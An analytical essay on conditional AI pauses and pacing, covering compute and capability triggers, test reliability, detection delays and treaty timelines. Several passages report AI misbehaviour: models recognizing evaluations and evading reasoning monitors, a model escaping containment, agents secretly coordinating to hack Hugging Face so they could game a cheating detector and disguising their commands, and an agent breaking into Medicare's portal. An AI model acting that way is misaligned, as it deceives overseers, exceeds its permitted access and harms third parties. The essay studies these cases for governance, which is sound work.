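Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A delay of years would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. That is a serious objection to a pause, but it has to be weighed against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and about 8 billion are alive. Even if AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. The calculation assumes that a pause would reduce the risk, which Amodei doubts. A conditional pause would delay no benefits until its trigger was met, and people could keep using most existing models during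 it.

Restarting might also be hard. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would frighten investors, so it "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace finds the fear of never restarting hard to understand, and compares it to the fear of a burning person who won't let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again.

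Grace's answer seems right about the very long run, since the chips and published research would still exist and people would still want cures and profits. A pause may well outlast its official end by some years, as wolajacy argues. But opponents of a pause can't rely equally on wolajacy's argument and on overhang, since investors who had left the field would not be stockpiling chips.

Amodei differs most from supporters of a pause in believing that AI can be built safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Pacing may be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is, a moderate slowdown would mostly postpone the danger, and its main use would be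 to give governments time to negotiate.

### Objections to pacing

Some opponents of a pause also oppose pacing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies in September to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" (The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). He also denied that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an embedded evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. He called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

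Sacks argued that companies need no permission from Washington to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. That is true of a company acting alone, as Anthropic showed two months later, but rivals would need permission to agree to slow down together, because their agreement could violate the Sherman Act.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because rules based on the current leaders' practices would suit those leaders. But Amodei's proposals lack some of what an incumbent would most want. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei would let states pass stricter safety laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. Congress could address the complaint about METR by having a public agency license or employ the evaluators.

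In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous, but doubts that the AI industry should police itself, particularly when the company winning the race proposes it. The November essay partly answers this objection by calling for public testing and a government power to block, but Anthropic sets its own pace until Congress passes such a law.

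Others doubt that AI is speeding up as the companies describe. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who said the companies were jumping on a "hype train". METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. This is better evidence than a company's own word, though someone who shares Sacks's view of METR will not find it decisive.

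### The missing mechanism

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, supports pacing but thinks a basic problem is that "no one knows what that means" in practice (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). Opponents can therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, while supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would bring. If progress alarms politicians before anyone has worked out a good mechanism, Leicht expects them to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two.

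Leicht describes three kinds of mechanism and would combine them in sequence. Input limits reduce the compute and other resources that go into improving AI. Safety gates, such as Amodei's power to block, require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time, roughly as a waiting period does. Input limits, unlike safety gates, do not need a capability threshold, so governments could use them to start slowing development without first agreeing on which capabilities are too dangerous.

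Leicht also points out that pacing might suit people who want AI to advance quickly. Their worst outcome is a crackdown in which the government takes control of who may build AI, which becomes more likely if the technology advances faster than the institutions meant to deal with it. Leicht regards a pause as a blunder because developers might resume from a worse position.

An input limit is the most concrete reply to the complaint about mechanisms. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the share going to capabilities research be capped. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The company keeps all its chips and can sell more of its product, which makes the rule easier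 to accept than a halt.

Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. A company might record capability research as product development, and an auditor would need to understand the work well enough to notice. Larsen and Dean do not think their cap is sufficient. They expect a 15% cap to gain about a year, which they would use to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the halt that MIRI proposes.

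## Can tests detect the threshold before the danger arrives?

Unlike a cap on research compute, a trigger requires a judgement about which models are dangerous. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and Amodei's proposed law both depend on someone noticing that a model is too dangerous, or soon will be, while there is still time to stop. Regulators could look at how much computation went into the model, what it can do in tests, or how much risk remains after accounting for its safeguards. None of these indicators is reliable yet, and developers can game all of them.

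| Indicator | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Better algorithms, and help from other models | Train a small model on a large one's output |
| Measured capability | Abilities that nobody tested or managed to draw out | Suppress the tested ability, or redefine the threshold |
| Judged risk | Dangers nobody thought of, and safeguards that fail in use | Give auditors a one-sided safety case and press them to approve it |

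### Compute thresholds go out of date

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) made the usual case for basing thresholds on the amount of computation used in training. That amount is easy to calculate, and the threshold is hard to get around because a developer who uses less computation generally gets a weaker and so less risky model. But this relationship holds only for a given model design and training method, and methods have improved quickly.

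In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and used the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from compute alone and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, whose members shared a training recipe. They found that *k* was about 0.168 and that *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

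Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP because models trained with that much compute are just becoming dangerous. Two years later, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The model would use less than 3% of the threshold and go unnoticed unless regulators had divided the threshold by six each year.

The sixfold figure was also uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. At the fiftyfold rate, the same model would need only 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP after two years.

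A fixed limit on training compute would not stop progress either. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3. More than half of the progress could therefore continue under the limit, though researchers might find better algorithms more slowly if they had less compute for experiments.

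Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Biden's executive order and California's vetoed bill both used 10<sup>26</sup> as their threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the US AI Diffusion Framework did too. All three would have missed most of that year's Claude models. They might still have caught the strongest ones, as a commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026) guesses that the largest models used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

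Lowering the threshold brings in more developers. On 30 November 2026 Sacks objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs because it could burden small companies and help rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's figure, published four days later, suggests that many frontier models are much closer to the proposed threshold, so it will be hard to find one that covers all frontier models and no others.

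A developer can also lower a model's counted computation by distillation, which trains the model on a larger model's output. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because they benefit from the computation used to train the larger model. A treaty would have to specify how much of that computation to add to the smaller model's total.

LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute only as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and having a way to update the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues designed their treaty this way. The approach is a sensible use of a crude measure, but if the threshold is too high, nobody will test a dangerous model that falls below it.

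### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that companies compare another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when compute grows, so it should not go out of date as a compute threshold does. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it to compute for this reason.

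Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of loss and not go beyond it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. He expects new "transformative capabilities" near a particular level but does not know what they will be, and says that today's tests may not cover them. This is the best argument for using a measure as general as loss, because a test of biology or hacking can only detect capabilities its designers thought of.

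But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own risks.

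Companies' figures are also hard to compare. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, the short pieces that a model predicts one at a time. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, and one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the second has a 20% lower loss per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would correct for this, but developers would have to keep that text out of their training data.

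Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous few years, but that progress on measures of capability has not sped up to match. Researchers disagree about why. A treaty based on loss might have triggered an alarm this year when one based on capability would not have.

### Why passing a test proves less than failing it

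Capability tests measure something closer to the danger itself. But most tests are still easier than the harmful act, so, as Righetti argued, failing one is better evidence of safety than passing it is of danger. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about viruses almost certainly cannot guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that can answer them might still be unable to.

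Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass a quick test. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 0.6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%, and few governments would halt a valuable project over that.

Righetti's controlled trials with non-experts would give policymakers stronger evidence. Suppose 70% of dangerous models pass such a trial but only 5% of harmless ones do. A pass would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous to 78%, but a failure would lower it only to about 7%, which is too high to clear the model. A regulator would need the quick test to rule danger out and the slower trial to establish it.

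Anthropic has used both kinds of test on biological risks and is still in what Karnofsky called the grey zone. Anthropic says one reason is that more powerful models are available by the time the slow studies finish. If the older model turns out to be dangerous, the newer one probably is too, but a reassuring result for the older model is weak evidence that the newer one is safe.

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer than they proved to be. In some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic wrote that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading others to act, and a treaty's trigger would depend on persuading others.

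Thresholds that trigger burdensome obligations also discourage honest reporting. GovAI explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would oblige it to build expensive protections or even pause. The company gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy and dropping its commitment to pause.

The rewritten policy also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had previously promised to make a case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year, and Anthropic no longer promises to make such a case when a model reaches it. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but governments could not let the parties to a treaty revise its trigger this way as their models approached it.

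Even a doubling in the pace of progress is hard to establish. Ho and colleagues simulated one and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that frontier progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of the factor of two they counted as a detection. They attribute recent gains largely to reasoning models, not to AI taking over research, so even a clear doubling would not by itself have shown that AI was improving itself.

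### Would the 2023 replication trigger have fired?

In the 2023 pause debate, an anonymous researcher proposed a pause once a model could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed for autonomous replication. Similar tests of later models give a rough idea of when developers would have had to stop.

The UK's AISI published its replication test, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is 75% of the groups, close to the 80% in the trigger, but the model was far less reliable than the trigger requires. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has an even chance of at least one success in ten. By the end of 2025, the best models AISI tested succeeded more than 60% of the time but still struggled with the later steps. On this test, the trigger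 would probably not have fired in 2025.

In 2026, however, Air and colleagues reported an 81% success rate, excluding runs the model refused. A model that completes the whole sequence 81% of the time must complete each step at least that often, so this one exceeded the 80% condition. The margin of safety was gone, and a trigger tied to this test would have fired in 2026 at the latest, perhaps earlier with a weaker model.

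The test was simplified, though, and a developer would have pointed that out. Governments would also have had to decide how to treat refusals. If a model refused in a quarter of the runs and succeeded in 81% of the rest, its overall success rate would be about 61%. Excluding refusals seems right when the worry is that someone will steal the model's weights, because the thief could train the model not to refuse. A developer that keeps its model secure could reasonably ask for refusals to count as failures.

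Depending on the test, the trigger might therefore have fired in 2026 or might not have fired yet. Governments could have avoided some of this uncertainty by naming the exact test, but a test chosen in 2023 might have been a poor guide to the danger by 2026.

### When models recognize tests

Righetti's asymmetry depends on a model performing as well as it can in the test. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. It reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of tests.

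AISI reached a similar conclusion about oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI said other methods could not yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

These findings do not show that models have been hiding dangerous abilities. But even a small chance that a model is hiding them makes it much less reassuring when the model fails a test. In the quick-test example, suppose that 89% of dangerous models pass instead of 99%, because some recognize the test and hold back. The chance that a model that fails is dangerous then rises from 0.6% to about 6%.

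Testers with access to a model's weights can partly correct a capability test by training the model on the task and seeing whether a hidden ability appears. Tests of how a model would choose to behave are harder to correct, because a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test may not do so elsewhere.

Kaplan responds that Anthropic would combine three measures: what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does itself. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. If each measure missed a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each also raised a false alarm for 20% of harmless models, 49% of harmless models would set off at least one alarm. The errors would probably not be independent, because a model that recognizes tests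 could defeat several measures at once.

### Judging that a model is safe

A treaty could ask experts to judge the overall risk instead of relying on single measurements. The experts could take account of security, safeguards and how a company uses its model. This approach best suits the purpose of a trigger, because a capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can steal.

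Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A developer could argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, but we are assuming that the model has one. It could argue that monitoring would catch any attempt to cause harm, but models are becoming harder to monitor. Or it could argue that the model has no inclination to cause harm, but the evidence would come largely from tests that the model may recognize. Each argument can lower the estimated risk without showing that the risk is below a strict limit.

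Westover also worries that, without an accepted method, auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Under a treaty, an institute might favor its own country's developers without being dishonest, because it finds familiar methods more convincing than foreign ones.

This gap in the science matters even more for ending a pause. Governments can use compute and capability to decide when to stop development, but not when to restart it. A year after a model triggers the pause, the amount of compute it used will not have changed, and it will still pass the capability test unless its developer removes the ability. Whichever indicator starts the pause, somebody has to judge that the risk has become acceptable before it can end.

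Unless governments are willing to wait indefinitely for proof of safety, they need to agree beforehand on what weaker evidence they will accept. Pachocki's milestone, something like a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning, is a practical compromise. Outsiders could check whether such a tool existed and test how well it worked. It would give researchers a definite goal and allow the pause to end, though it would not prove that the next model was safe.

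### Setting the threshold low

The best reply to this uncertainty is that a trigger does not have to be precise if it is set low enough. Suppose that models become dangerous at 100 points on some scale, and that measurements have a standard error of 20 points. With the threshold at 100, half of the models that had just become dangerous would score below it. Lowering the threshold to 60 would reduce that share to about 2%, but a harmless model at 50 would then trigger a pause about 31% of the time.

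Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic could strengthen its safeguards on ambiguous evidence in May 2025 because the added burden was reasonable. The company doubts that this will remain true at higher levels, and halting every frontier project would be a far greater burden.

False alarms could also discredit the treaty. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early but may leave society exposed if they wait. A pause that ended with no danger found would make the next one harder to justify, even if the threshold had worked as intended.

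A treaty can reduce this drawback by starting with measures milder than a halt. Crossing a low threshold might trigger an audit and stricter security requirements, and development would stop only if the audit went badly. But the halt would then depend on the auditors' judgement again. To avoid this, governments would have to accept an automatic halt at the low threshold. Several frontier models may already be above it, so the pause might begin on the day the treaty took effect.

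## Would enough time remain between the trigger and the danger?

How low a threshold has to be depends on how long it takes to stop AI development and how far AI advances in the meantime. Westover compared waiting for a trigger to braking near the edge of a cliff. Figures for the speed and braking distance make it possible to calculate how low the threshold must be, though some of these figures are guesses.

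### How far below the danger the trigger must be

Let *L* be the total delay, from the moment a model crosses the threshold until development has stopped everywhere. It includes the time to detect the crossing, the time to decide that it counts, and the time to stop. If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months, it doubles *L*/*D* times during the delay, so

trigger = dangerous level × 2<sup>−*L*/*D*</sup>

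Suppose development stops 12 months after models reach the trigger, and capability doubles every 4 months. Capability would double three times in that period, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If governments set it at one half instead, models would reach four times the dangerous level before development stopped.

METR's measure of the longest software task that a model can complete half the time gives a real value for *D*. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that the January 2026 revision lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 to 131 days, from 165 under the old method. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimates that growth since 2024 has been about tenfold a year, or a doubling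 every 3.6 months. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which could mean a doubling time of about two months.

Nobody knows what length of task a model must be able to do before it is dangerous. The table uses 40 hours, a guess that TakeOverBench adopted in January 2026. The delays are also invented. They are six months for a treaty that is already in force and works well, 12 months for one that works slowly, and 30 months if governments begin negotiating only when a model reaches the trigger.

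| Doubling time | Trigger if *L* is 6 months | Trigger if *L* is 12 months | Trigger if *L* is 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 22 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| 131 days | 15 hours | 5.8 hours | 19 minutes |
| 3.6 months | 13 hours | 4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 2 months | 5 hours | 38 minutes | 4 seconds |

A treaty signed beforehand could work with a trigger in the first column if progress has not sped up too much. Every figure in the last column is below the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR reported for GPT-5 in August 2025. On these assumptions, governments that had not begun negotiating by then were already too late.

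Negotiators can also calculate the benefit of shortening the delay. With a doubling time of 131 days, each month cut from the delay lets them set the trigger about 17% higher, which makes a false alarm less likely.

### Weak points in the calculation

Because capability grows so fast, a twofold error in the dangerous level would mistime the pause by only about four months. Development would stop too early if the true level were 80 hours instead of 40, and too late if it were 20 hours. But guesses can be further off than that. TakeOverBench used eight hours before it changed to 40, and at METR's rate that gap is about ten months of progress.

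Measurement adds an error of similar size. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in the January revision, was 2.3 times its best estimate of about 5 hours and 20 minutes. A factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months of progress. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could not have reliably confirmed a 40-hour time horizon, but it could have checked most of the triggers in the table, which is another reason to set a trigger low.

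Growth may also speed up during the delay. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a 12-month delay, capability would double four and a half times, and the trigger would have to be at about 1/23 of the dangerous level instead of 1/8. In March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data much better than a curve that accelerates without limit, but those data end before the recent speed-up. The post on tenfold growth predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Amodei reported the opposite in September 2026, so a treaty's designers would be unwise to count on a slowdown.

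A sudden jump is harder to allow for. If one discovery could make models four times as capable, the trigger would have to be a quarter as high, or 1/32 in the first example. If a larger jump took models from below the trigger to above the dangerous level, the trigger would leave no time. A standing cap on compute might not prevent such a jump, because it could come from a better algorithm.

### How long detection takes

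The slowest detection on record is probably the Australian Medicare case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from emails and text messages that the government released. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

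OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and by 15 September they had confirmed that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the kind of body that would judge the evidence under a treaty, nine days after the email.

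| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

At METR's rate, the capability of leading models would have grown by about 60% in those 92 days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter. The company took most of the time, but Australia's nine days would also count towards *L*. A treaty could remove most of those nine days by naming a contact who is always on duty.

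The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because a trigger would normally depend on scheduled tests, not on someone finding an old incident, but scheduled tests also take time. METR says the thousand or so runs in one of its task-length evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also lacks the staff to test every model, and its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a result. The time between tests would add to the delay, since a model could cross the threshold the day after passing a test.

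Detection can be quick when a model is monitored. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

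### The Hugging Face attack as a test of decisions

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing yet to a trigger, because it alarmed both governments and companies and came with a lot of evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. Some of those agents looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software.

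Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They already knew how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read a record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they wanted to learn how the program worked. One agent found valid Hugging Face credentials online on 10 July, and the next day the agents were running their own code on the company's servers.

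METR found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined because they thought the research would help their peers. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had at least once made it look as if it had run a different command. An institute deciding whether a model was dangerous would depend on records like these.

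The attack followed two months of warning signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, had taken over part of Artifactory by 26 June, and caused an outage on 4 July (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw, but agents were using a new message board within days. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Reuters found that the agents had been loose for about a week before OpenAI noticed (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*). OpenAI concluded that its product safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe.

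On 23 July, 12 days after the break-in, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By 10 September, three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. A Senate subcommittee questioned researchers and lawyers about rogue AI on 30 September, according to *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse).

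*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety on 19 November to work on legislation. That was 131 days after the break-in, the same as METR's doubling time. By the formula, a trigger that went off in July would have had to be set at half the dangerous level to allow for that delay, and in November Congress was still deciding what to do.

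OpenAI acted sooner, saying on 18 August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued with smaller ones. Besides the attack, it was responding to tests indicating that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported. Less than a week after the escape on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause, which covered training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models.

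The attack is imperfect evidence about a treaty, because no government had promised to act in response to such an event. A treaty would settle the debate over whether to have a rule, but investigators would still need time to establish the facts. METR published its findings 44 days after the attack ended, even though its investigators had OpenAI's cooperation and spent only six days at the company. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded whether the agents that carried out the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances. An AISI would need to know that before it called the risk unacceptable.

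One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If that is right, a treaty that requires a clearer sign might never be triggered. An institute might have to decide based on the evidence it could collect in a few weeks.

### Stopping everywhere

The final part of *L* is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has stopped all frontier development before. One company can stop a training run within hours of deciding to. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies nationwide to pace development now, with little setup time. Their simplest version is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. They add that preparation would make pacing more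 effective and less costly.

That estimate assumes a government that has the legal power and wants to use it. Several countries acting together would take longer, since each would also want to check on the others. MIRI's draft agreement gives countries 120 days to move their large clusters into declared facilities. Doing that after the trigger would use up most of one doubling time, so a treaty should require it on signing. It should also require governments to start appointing inspectors and tracking chips then, since both could begin long before anyone had to stop training.

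### How long treaties take

If governments have no treaty when the warning comes, negotiating one is likely to be the longest part of the delay. Three agreements, two on nuclear weapons and one on ozone-depleting chemicals, give a sense of the range of negotiating times.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Time from talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | About 5 years |
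| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |

Even the fastest of these took long enough for almost five doublings at METR's rate. The last two were quicker than the three or four years Manheim gives for nuclear arms talks, but both built on earlier agreements, and an AI treaty would have none to build on. The Montreal Protocol followed a framework convention that governments had agreed in 1985, and New START replaced an earlier treaty between the same two countries, which already knew how to inspect each other's missiles.

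Fear can shorten negotiations. Nuclear test-ban talks had dragged on for four years when the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962. Negotiators later finished the treaty's text in Moscow in under two weeks, partly because they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The treaty was in force a year after the crisis. Frightened governments might likewise agree quickly on AI by leaving out whatever they could not check, such as research on algorithms.

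Little time might remain. In September 2026, Amodei warned of a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. If governments had begun treaty talks that month and moved as fast as they did on New START, their treaty would take effect in mid-2028. A treaty already in force with a six-month delay would start a pause just in time, provided that somebody declared the trigger met at once.

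### What slowing down would add

Pacing could lengthen the time available. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time several measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
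| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones | Lasts until AI reaches them |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| Cap of 15% on compute for capability research | About a year to runaway improvement | Starts in January 2027 |

Lifland took the first three estimates from the project's own modelling, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Research leads to better algorithms, which lead to more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. Progress in the simulation depends on compute for training and experiments and on human and automated labour. A pacing measure reduces one of these inputs or postpones its use, and the estimated delay is the difference between the dates with and without the measure.

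The results mostly follow from this loop. If researchers must always wait 60 days for a new model, its help with research arrives about 60 days late, so the first milestone comes roughly 60 days later. The second milestone is delayed further because more generations of models have each started late. Postponing one pretraining run gains much less time, because researchers keep improving algorithms and use the improvements when the run begins. A 15% cap gains more because it takes away compute that researchers need for experiments every month.

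These figures depend heavily on how strongly AI's help feeds back into research. If experiments soon become the bottleneck, or new ideas become much harder to find, restricting the use of new models should matter less. If the feedback is very strong, the last stages may pass so quickly that even a large reduction in inputs gains little time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the project's AI Futures Model, built by a METR researcher. Nobody can check either version against a period in which AI did most of the research, because there has not been one.

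The project acknowledges much of this uncertainty. Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions and calls the assumptions behind them generous, but he thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean call their year a rough estimate and are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. The estimates are most useful for comparing measures. A cap estimated to gain a year would probably gain far more time than a postponed run estimated to gain three days, even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of two.

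Some recorded delays lasted longer than the time the waits would gain. Two months is shorter than the 92 days that news of the Medicare breach took to reach the prime minister's office. Only the year gained from the cap would cover the whole 12-month delay in the first example.

Pacing would also make a trigger easier to set. If it stretched the doubling time from four months to eight, governments could set the trigger for a treaty with a 12-month delay at about 35% of the dangerous level instead of 12.5%. They could then wait for stronger evidence before stopping, or keep the lower trigger and have 12 extra months in case something went wrong.

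### The cost of stopping early

If the estimates behind a low trigger are right, development stops just as models reach the dangerous level, so no development time is lost. Time is lost if the parties act faster than expected. If they needed only three months instead of 12, a trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level would stop development at about one fifth of that level, nine months earlier than necessary. A treaty could reduce this loss by letting training continue under close supervision while the time left before the dangerous level was still comfortably longer than the parties needed to act.

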